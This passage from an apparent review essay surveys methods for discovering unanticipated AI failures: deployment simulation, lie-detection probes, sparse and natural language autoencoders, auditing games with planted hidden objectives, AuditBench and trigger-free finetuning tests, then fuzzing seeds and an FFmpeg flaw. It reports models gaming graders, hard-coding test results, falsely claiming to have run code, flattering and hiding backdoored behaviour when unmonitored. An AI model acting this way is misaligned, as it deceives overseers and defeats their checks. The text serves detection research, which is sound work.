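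Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may since have been changed or deleted. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, as AISI found in July 2026. So Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network access.

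They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A third model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

The original conversation helps less when the new model does something quite different from the old one, and a new kind of failure may well begin that way. If an agent wrote to the maintainer of a software project, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's exercise, the second model would have to make up the maintainer's answers. OpenAI already uses such simulations to compare models. In one with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as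 Sol.

### A public substitute for private records

Outside evaluators can't normally see a company's conversations with its users, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. People who agreed to have their anonymised conversations published got free access to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer models write the final reply. On average, the resulting rates of misbehavior differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Forecasts from WildChat are useful for a rough picture but would often mislead someone choosing between two similar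 models.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report that requests from WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. The requests were then over a year old, and the people who wrote them had been talking to models with different faults. So a seed can expose a new failure even if it comes from an old conversation in which nothing went wrong.

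WildChat did much worse on six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge honesty. When Williams and colleagues removed that reasoning in their test, the average error in categories other than disallowed content rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance.

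Sheahan and Carroll then compared recorded use with invented scenarios. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without giving it a list of faults. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods ranked them almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The agreement is surprising because Petri's scenarios test for serious misconduct, such as deception and resisting oversight, while WildChat is mostly short, everyday requests.

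Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and don't choose between them. Everyday failures may indicate how a model behaves when more is at stake, or Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday failures too. The two sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates may account for part of the agreement. But two methods can rank models in the same order while finding different faults in each. An evaluator could perhaps use either method to learn which model is safer, but can't assume they are interchangeable for finding out what is wrong with a particular model.

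### Reading the users' reactions

Deployment simulation stops at the new model's reply, so it never shows how the user would have responded. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that starts from users' actual responses. A language model reads past ChatGPT conversations and looks for ones where the user's mood gets worse. Without being told which faults to expect, it then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused this, quotes the evidence, and rates the severity from 0 to 7. Models then group the findings by theme.

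In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all the data was gone. A judge who saw only the code would have struggled to spot the mistake, but the user's next message made it obvious. In another case, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer to continue, eight times in a row, until the user told it to stop. No single message was faulty, so a judge reading them one at a time would probably have passed them all.

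Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Mood is therefore a real signal but a fairly weak one. Suppose it worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the flagged conversations are clean, and they account for only

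(0.10 × 2%) / (0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 1%) ≈ 18%

of the conversations with violations. The other 82% would be among users whose mood didn't worsen. Sheahan does not report the actual rates, so these figures are only an illustration, but a doubled risk in a small group will always leave most violations outside it.

The results also depend on how capable the judge is. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 did better than the older o1. Sheahan concludes that o1, released about a year before, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. The method reproduced known differences between models, such as complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o, which is some evidence that it finds real patterns.

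Starting tests from recorded use also causes an unavoidable delay. Users can react only to a model that is already in use, so the first people to encounter a fault have to suffer it. Developers can then add it to the faults they measure in the next simulation.

### What the records leave out

Evaluators who start from recorded use still choose which records to use. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues left out users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. They also excluded employees, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, the programming interface other companies use to build products, and Temporary Chats, which people may well prefer for sensitive subjects. For technical reasons, they left out conversations with attached files too. Most of these exclusions protect privacy or avoid practical problems, but they also limit which failures the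 simulation can find. If a model misreads only uploaded medical reports, a simulation without attachments won't reveal it, however many conversations it includes.

The requests also come from people who were talking to an older model. Users learn what a model can do and ask accordingly, so when a new model gains an ability or a tool, few old conversations will require it. The GPT-5 models were fairly similar to one another, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do. Use also changes between model releases. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

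Sample size limits how rare a failure this method can find. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. A random sample will also contain few determined attackers, and those few were attacking the old model's defences. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests, which it still considers better for rare but severe harms.

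Some harms fall on people outside the conversation. In one of Sheahan's cases, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and the method found the case only because the user became anxious about her reply. In another, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge noticed because the message expressed distress, and Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch". A fraudster who wrote a cheerful message would probably have escaped notice. The victim might complain to the police or an incident database, but would not have appeared in ChatGPT's records.

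Other harms please the user. The 2025 update to GPT-4o would have had constant opportunities to flatter people in ordinary conversations, so a simulation would probably have contained many examples. But the 20 categories don't include sycophancy, although encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions are close to it, so the audit would have had to recognise the flattery as a fault without being told to look for it. Sheahan's method would have been even less likely to find it, because people who enjoy flattery seldom get upset about it.

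## The view that failures can be read from the model without naming them first

Users who enjoy flattery don't complain about it, so a flattering model may leave no trace in the records of its use. The flattery may still leave a trace in the model's activations, because the model computes every reply from them. On this view, evaluators should look for faults in the model's internals without first guessing what those faults are. Interpretability methods vary a lot in how much of this guessing they remove.

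### What a linear probe can detect

Probes remove the least. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers choose both so that, as far as possible, the labelled lies score above zero and the honest replies score below it. Zero is the cutoff for an alarm.

Suppose that every lie in the training data follows an instruction to deceive, and that an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the model is saying something false, and the second is 3 if its instructions tell it to deceive. Each is otherwise 0. Every lie is then (1, 3) and every honest reply is (0, 0). A simple method uses the difference between the two group averages as the weights, so w = (1, 3), and sets b = -5 to put zero halfway between the groups.

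| Reply | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lie told on instruction | 1 + 9 - 5 = 5 | Alarm, correctly |
| Honest reply | 0 + 0 - 5 = -5 | No alarm, correctly |
| Lie that nobody asked for | 1 + 0 - 5 = -4 | Missed |
| True statement under an instruction to deceive | 0 + 9 - 5 = 4 | False alarm |

The probe sorts its training data perfectly, but it has mostly learned to detect the instruction. More data of the same kind would not correct this.

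Real training data can have a similar flaw. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard data for these probes consist of the same statement produced once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. The paper reports that such a probe failed on part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. It did not detect the lies in one of the seven datasets, which was built from questions about hazardous knowledge. A second probe, which reads the model's activations after someone asks whether its last reply was deceptive, also missed them. Only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected these lies, and building it requires labelled examples of them.

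Small changes in form can also make a probe fail. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negative, because they confuse lying with negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly on the same kind of content in a chat.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much evaluators gain by knowing the type of deception. A single universal probe raised the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper bound, though their experiments with synthetic data suggest that evaluators could reach it if they knew the type beforehand.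 They therefore advise organisations to define their threats and build a probe for each, which means evaluators still start from a list of threats.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to break each activation into a few parts and then put it back together. The parts come from a long list of *features*, and most features are inactive at any moment. The network first computes how strongly each feature is present:

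f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The network then rebuilds the activation from the features:

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the pattern that one feature contributes, usually held to a fixed length. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

loss = ‖h - ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) gives the same loss for the transcoder, a closely related method that predicts the output of one part of a model instead of reconstructing an activation.

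The list of features is long because models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers. The concepts therefore overlap, and separating them can produce features for French, computer code, or behaviour that matters to safety. In principle, an evaluator could browse the list and find a feature for flattery without having suspected flattery.

However, the loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that features nobody can read would score just as well in training.

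### The choices that come back

Researchers still have to choose the text they train a sparse autoencoder on. The autoencoder learns from the activations this text produces, so it is unlikely to form a feature for a concept that never comes up in the text.

They also fix the number of features in advance, so some patterns may not get one. Suppose one pattern appears in one activation in a thousand, and a feature for it would cut the error by 1 each time. That feature would cut the average error by 0.001. Another pattern appears in one activation in a million, and a feature for it would cut the error by 100 each time, but would cut the average error by only 0.0001. If one feature is left, the more common pattern gets it. A dangerous behaviour that the model shows only in unusual situations is likely to resemble the rarer pattern.

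The penalty removes faint patterns too. If a pattern has strength *a* in an activation and doesn't overlap with any other, its share of the loss is

(a - f)² + λf

which is smallest when f = a - λ/2, or when f = 0 if *a* is below λ/2. A trace weaker than λ/2 therefore disappears from the feature list altogether. Researchers can lower λ to recover it, but then more features are active at once and the list becomes harder to read.

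The features that survive have no names. A person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate each one most strongly and describe what they have in common. The description is often roughly right but misses what the feature responds to. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) report that a model described one feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, when it responded to informal French. An analyst looking for features related to French would have skipped it.

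Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system of agents to improve such descriptions. One agent proposes a description, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the description where it failed. In the French case, every revision identified the language. A revised description ranked first for 64% of features when the agents used GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time, so these win rates alone are weak evidence that revising helps.

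Finally, somebody has to choose which of the many thousands of features to read, and a second agent in the same system automates this choice. For example, when a user asks for features related to Spanish, the agent collects prompts in Spanish and other languages, tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the rest, and discards features with only small differences. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. The features kept for five language families, computer code, mathematics and harmful content were all significantly more active on matching prompts than on random ones.

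This is useful for finding where a model represents a known subject, but not for deciding which subject to worry about. In the system's safety test, the user asked for a feature related to hazardous content and specifically mentioned explosives.

Researchers who trace a model's computation usually pick one answer and look for the features that contributed to it. Cho and colleagues instead sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions and grouped them by both their meaning and the features that contributed to them. This removed the need to pick an answer, although they still had to choose the questions.

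### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a fault they had not been told about. They deliberately trained a fault into a model, called a *planted behaviour*, so that they could check the auditors' findings against a known answer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a language model acquired a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A *reward model* is a model that scores replies, and developers often use one to train language models. The researchers first trained their model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which supposedly found that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others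 were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. This is good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a failure without naming it first. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success in this game depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained documents describing the fault.

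AI agents later replayed the game, which let researchers compare tools over many attempts. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, but when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were crucial to finding the objective. Anthropic had used the game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

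The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that the sparse autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. A developer can still benefit, since it has the data and doesn't need to know which documents matter, but outside evaluators usually can't access the data.

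Even complete access doesn't remove the effect of a first guess. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again, agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all of it. The invented study was in the early data, but the agents that could search everything assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

### Describing activations in plain language

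Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the *natural language autoencoder*, replaces the list of features with English. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a short description *z*. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small average error:

loss = average of ‖h - R(z)‖²

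where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved enough information to account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

In the hidden-objective game, agents with this tool found the objective without access to training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. In a typical success, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions that identified the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The researchers had trained the tool on general text that did not mention the study, but they had built it from a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on text about the study. The tool also had to read the right layer, since descriptions from a tool trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The descriptions helped agents explain the odd habits they had noticed but did not significantly increase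 how many they found.

The same pattern appears in audits of real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask a more targeted tool about this. However, the failure was already plain from the replies, and the descriptions revealed only its cause.

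A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to the discovery of an unnamed failure. The model was told not to use macros (shortcuts that generate code), but it used one and added a line to its program claiming that it hadn't. Its written output never mentioned being graded, but the descriptions of its activations suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. An example is the finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believes it is being tested without saying so. The descriptions mention tests less often when researchers make the scenario more realistic, as one would expect, but they would also do so if the activation recorded only that the prompt looked artificial.

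Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found direct evidence that more accurate reconstruction does not guarantee more useful descriptions. They trained these tools for 500 rounds on a small Qwen model. After about the first 100, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem. Information that an auditor wants may not help much in rebuilding the activation.

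The descriptions also contain false statements, so researchers trust recurring themes more than single details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that some descriptions come from the describing model's own processing instead of the audited model's. But the descriptions do draw on more than the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the tool to copies of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. Although the copies read identical text, the descriptions named each copy's own secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

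Evaluators must also choose which activations to describe. Each description takes about 500 tokens (short pieces of text), so covering a conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. In one test, a model that had the chance to blackmail an engineer wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described activations at 50 random points in each response and often missed this suspicion, although a reader of the full response could see it.

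*Activation oracles* avoid some of this by answering a direct question about an activation, but someone must first think of the question. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented answers and vagueness among the oracles' problems, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports blind spots for particular concepts.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults that nobody had planted. They ran models 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat. Another model flagged unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, in 26 of 30 replies, Google's Gemma 3 misread what a function called randomNum would return. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one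 of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked a predictor model whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Giving it sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The experiment tests explanation more than discovery, and the predictor could read activations but not alter them. Still, the system had found these behaviours by reading replies, without a list of faults.

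### AuditBench

The hidden-objective game used one model, so a tool might have done well because it suited that model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to compare tools more broadly. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained harder than the other not to confess.

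An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The table shows what happened when Sheshadri and colleagues added some of the other tools:

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
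| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all had another model write varied prompts. Without those prompts, the techniques added nothing, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all. The agent never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

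One planted behaviour shows why the varied prompts helped. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read or alter activations helped. When the prompting tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

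Petri's transcripts lowered the agent's success rate. Petri's default seeds concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, so the agent spent its time on hypotheses such as self-preservation and missed behaviours that it would normally have found.

How much interpretability tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government and so gave the agent topics to ask about. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that use a helper model.

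On models trained more strongly against confessing, the activation tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone, partly because the agent had trouble interpreting their output. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

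The design of the tools also limited what they could detect. The sparse autoencoder read activations from 50 general prompts, and an activation exists only for a particular input. If none of the 50 prompts triggers a behaviour, the activations may contain little sign of it. Interpretability can therefore make a weak sign of a failure easier to recognise, but evaluators still need an input that produces it.

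These results don't settle how useful interpretability is. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow training, which tends to leave unusually readable traces, so real faults may be harder to find in a model's internals. But the planting also helped the tools that performed best. Text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in more than 80% of runs, and no tool helped much on the hardest models. A more capable agent might also have made better use of the features that Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood.

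### Finding a behaviour without its trigger

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when triggered by instructions implying that nobody would review their replies. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, none of which used the trigger, did not distinguish the five models from their controls.

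Their alternative is to train the model a little further and see how fast it learns to misbehave. The idea is that a model that already has a behaviour needs less training to show it openly. The evaluator collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, without the trigger, and trains the model on them while allowing only a random fraction *p* of its trainable weights to change. The evaluator repeats this with all of those weights free to change, then calculates

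R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them)

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. A high R at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there. The fraction matters, because with too few weights no model learns anything, and with all of them every model learns quickly.

With 5% of the weights, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls. The method also worked on a fault nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't, but other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. At 5%, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours the search had never found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

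The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues tested seven AuditBench models with examples that were only related to it. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid release of advanced systems. The method distinguished all seven from the original model, although the researchers had selected models that showed their planted behaviour clearly.

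With this method, an evaluator mostly doesn't need to find an input that triggers the failure, but must still suspect the right kind of behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, so a developer would learn that something is wrong without knowing when it happens. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. False alarms matter in an audit, which is why Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models alongside their three saboteurs. The auditors correctly flagged neither harmless model. To use limited-parameter finetuning on a new model, an evaluator would have to decide which behaviours to check and would need a separate set of examples for each.

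## Does more search make up for a poor starting set?

Every method described so far needs a starting point, whether a file, a list of threats or a few hundred examples of bad behaviour. People who build guided search tools argue that a poor start matters less when the search learns from its own results. Fuzzing is the best place to check this, because researchers can run the same fuzzer on the same program with different seeds and measure how much of the code each run reaches.

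### From under 1% to 38%

Herrera and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on readelf, a program that displays the contents of Linux executables. They ran three guided fuzzers, AFLFast, honggfuzz and AFL++, for ten hours at a time from three starting sets: a string of assorted printable characters, one valid executable, and 366 executables selected from a collection of 104,737.

AFLFast reached less than 1% of readelf's code when it started from the string and about 38% when it started from the valid executable. The fuzzer, the program and the running time were the same, so the seed caused the difference. Herrera and colleagues attribute the poor result to readelf's checks on the opening bytes of a file, which the string fails.

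With the valid executable, AFL++ beat the other two fuzzers by around 15%. The 366 files raised AFL++ to about 60% but hardly helped the others. The best fuzzer therefore gained the most from the larger set, when it should have gained the least if better search could substitute for better seeds. This may be specific to readelf, since AFL++ showed no such gain on five other programs.

### Where better search closes the gap

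In their main experiment, Herrera and colleagues compared six choices of seeds: every file they had collected from the web, a near-empty file, the seeds supplied with the benchmark, and small subsets picked by three different tools. Each tool looks for a few files that together make the program run the same code as the whole collection does. They ran every combination of fuzzer, program and seeds thirty times, for 18 hours each time.

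They ran many of these tests with both AFL and AFL++. AFL++ had extra feedback switched on, which let it copy expected values from the program's comparisons. The table shows how much of each program's code the two fuzzers reached from a near-empty file and from files selected by one of the tools:

| Program and input | AFL, near-empty file | AFL++, near-empty file | AFL, selected files | AFL++, selected files |
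|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeType (fonts) | 17.3% | 33.9% | 47.6% | 44.8% |
| libpng (PNG images) | 19.3% | 29.7% | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| libarchive (compressed files) | 17.8% | 23.1% | 18.5% | 20.1% |
| json (structured text) | 90.0% | 90.2% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| guetzli (JPEG images) | 31.1% | 30.3% | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Poppler (PDF documents) | 1.5% | 1.8% | 41.4% | 36.7% |

For json, the seeds hardly mattered. For FreeType, the gap between the near-empty file and the selected files was 30 percentage points with AFL and 11 with AFL++, so better feedback made up for most of the poor start. For libarchive, AFL++ did slightly better from the near-empty file than from the selected files. But for Poppler, the extra feedback gained only 0.3 points. The thirty trials gave almost identical results, which suggests that they all got stuck in the same place.

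Two of the benchmark's targets help explain the pattern. One, in libpng, needs an image containing a section labelled "sRGB". AFL never reached it from the near-empty file, while AFL++ took 20 minutes on average. The label is a single value that a fuzzer can copy from a comparison in the program. The other target, in FreeType, needs a composite glyph, a character assembled from other characters. Neither fuzzer ever built one from the near-empty file, but the collected fonts reached the target immediately. A composite glyph has several parts that must fit together, and no single comparison supplies them all. PDF documents probably pose the same problem on a larger scale.

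The seeds also affected which bugs the fuzzers found. AFL found two bugs in Poppler only when it started from selected files. Seven fuzzers in an earlier evaluation had missed both, although tests on that benchmark had used over 200,000 processor-hours. Even with the selected files, the bugs went undetected for an average of more than 15 of the 18 hours, so finding them may have been partly luck.

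### When a good seed gets in the way

A larger starting set is not always better. When Herrera and colleagues tested guetzli with all 120,000 JPEG files they had collected, it ran less than one test per second. Neither fuzzer finished a first pass through the files in 18 hours, so neither mutated any of them, and both missed a bug that AFL found with every selected subset.

The near-empty file was the start most likely to miss a bug altogether, but it still led to 41 bugs, and for 21 of them it was the fastest start or tied for fastest. One of the 41 was an endless loop in libtiff, a library for TIFF images. AFL found it in 11 of 30 trials from the near-empty file and in at most one from any other start. The collected images made this bug harder to find because they already contained well-formed lists of image directories, which mutations probably just broke. Starting from almost nothing,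 AFL could build a malformed list that looped back on itself.

Earlier work showed that the choice among ordinary files matters when a fuzzer has no feedback. *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing* (Rebert, Cha and colleagues, 2014) compared six selection algorithms over more than 650 processor-days and found 240 bugs in eight applications. The choice of algorithm could greatly change the number of bugs found, and the method in Peach, a well-known fuzzer, may have been no better than picking files at random. Herrera and colleagues, who used guided fuzzers, found no significant difference between their three selection tools. Feedback may even out small differences between reasonable starting sets without making up for a very poor one, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

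Where the seeds come from can matter as well as how many there are. *Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested the software that runs Java programs. The team's best method picked seed programs with different internal structures, and it outperformed the full standard set by 142% to 269%. They reported 25 new bugs to developers, who confirmed or fixed 21. Seven of the bugs appeared only when the team started from ordinary Java programs instead of the sets researchers usually use.

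Seeds can also come from earlier searches. In *Improving Seed Quality with Historical Fuzzing Results*, Li, Zeng and colleagues enlarged a starting set from 20 files to 100 using files that previous fuzzing runs had produced, which raised the number of branches the fuzzer reached by up to 14%. Five previous runs on one network tool had each found between 103 and 451 jumps in the code that none of the other four found, so a single run was far from exhaustive. A tester who starts from such seeds benefits from the computing time used in the earlier runs.

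Language models can now help gather or write seeds. In *SeedAIchemy* (2025), seeds collected with a model's help reached significantly more code than naive ones, but less than the benchmark's own seeds on five of nine programs. *Fuzzwise* (2025) gives an example where two starting sets both led to 100% coverage of a small Java program within five minutes, but the set built with the paper's method exposed eight errors, more than the other set did. This is only one program, but it shows that running every line of code can still miss errors.

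### The video frame with 65,536 slices

A flaw in FFmpeg is a much more serious example. Nearly every major video service uses this library to decode video, and researchers have fuzzed it heavily for years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a vulnerability in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years.

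The flaw is in the code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into one or more slices. It works as follows:

1. The decoder numbers the slices from zero, using a counter with room for billions of values.
2. A table records which slice owns each small block of the picture. Each entry has only 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535.
3. Before decoding starts, the program fills the table with 65,535, which it uses to mean "no slice owns this block".
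4. If a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535. When the decoder checks whether a neighbouring block belongs to this slice, it can find 65,535 in an entry for a block that doesn't exist. It takes the block to be real and writes outside its memory.

Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so a tester could have added thousands more ordinary videos to the starting set without triggering the flaw. Decoding these videos already runs the line that compares slice numbers, so a fuzzer guided only by whether an input reaches new code is not steered toward trying more slices.

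AFL does take some account of repetition. According to the design notes preserved by AFL++, it counts how often each jump in the code occurs and sorts the counts into eight groups: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. Debian's *MapDensity.md*, documentation distributed with a recent version of AFL++, lists the same groups. AFL keeps an input that moves a count into a new group, so it could progress in steps from one slice to 128. But it treats 128 slices and 60,000 slices alike. In the original design, the counter can also wrap around to zero, so a very long loop may look like a short one.

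Getting from 128 slices to 65,536 takes nine doublings. Suppose that one test in 10,000 happens to double the number of slices. If AFL kept the file after each doubling, it would need about

9 × 10,000 = 90,000 tests

or 90 seconds at 1,000 tests a second. Because AFL discards the files in between, all nine doublings have to happen in a single test. If they are independent, that takes an average of

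10,000^9 = 10^36 tests

A real mutation can copy many slices at once, so the true odds are different, but the missing feedback has the same effect as when a program compares a whole marker in one step. AFL also abandons tests that take more than about five times as long as its original inputs, and a frame with tens of thousands of slices might well exceed that limit.

AddressSanitizer would have reported the faulty write, so the difficulty was triggering the flaw rather than recognising it. A tester could have rewarded the fuzzer for higher slice counts or written a file with 65,536 slices, but either approach would have required suspecting the slice counter first.

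A model that reads the code can identify a possible flaw from the mismatch between the counter and the table, then work backwards to an input that exploits it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, costing roughly $10,000 in total, found this flaw and several others. Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They did not give a fuzzer the same budget, so the case shows that a different approach could find something that years of fuzzing had missed, but not which approach finds more bugs for the money.

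### What a code-reading model starts from

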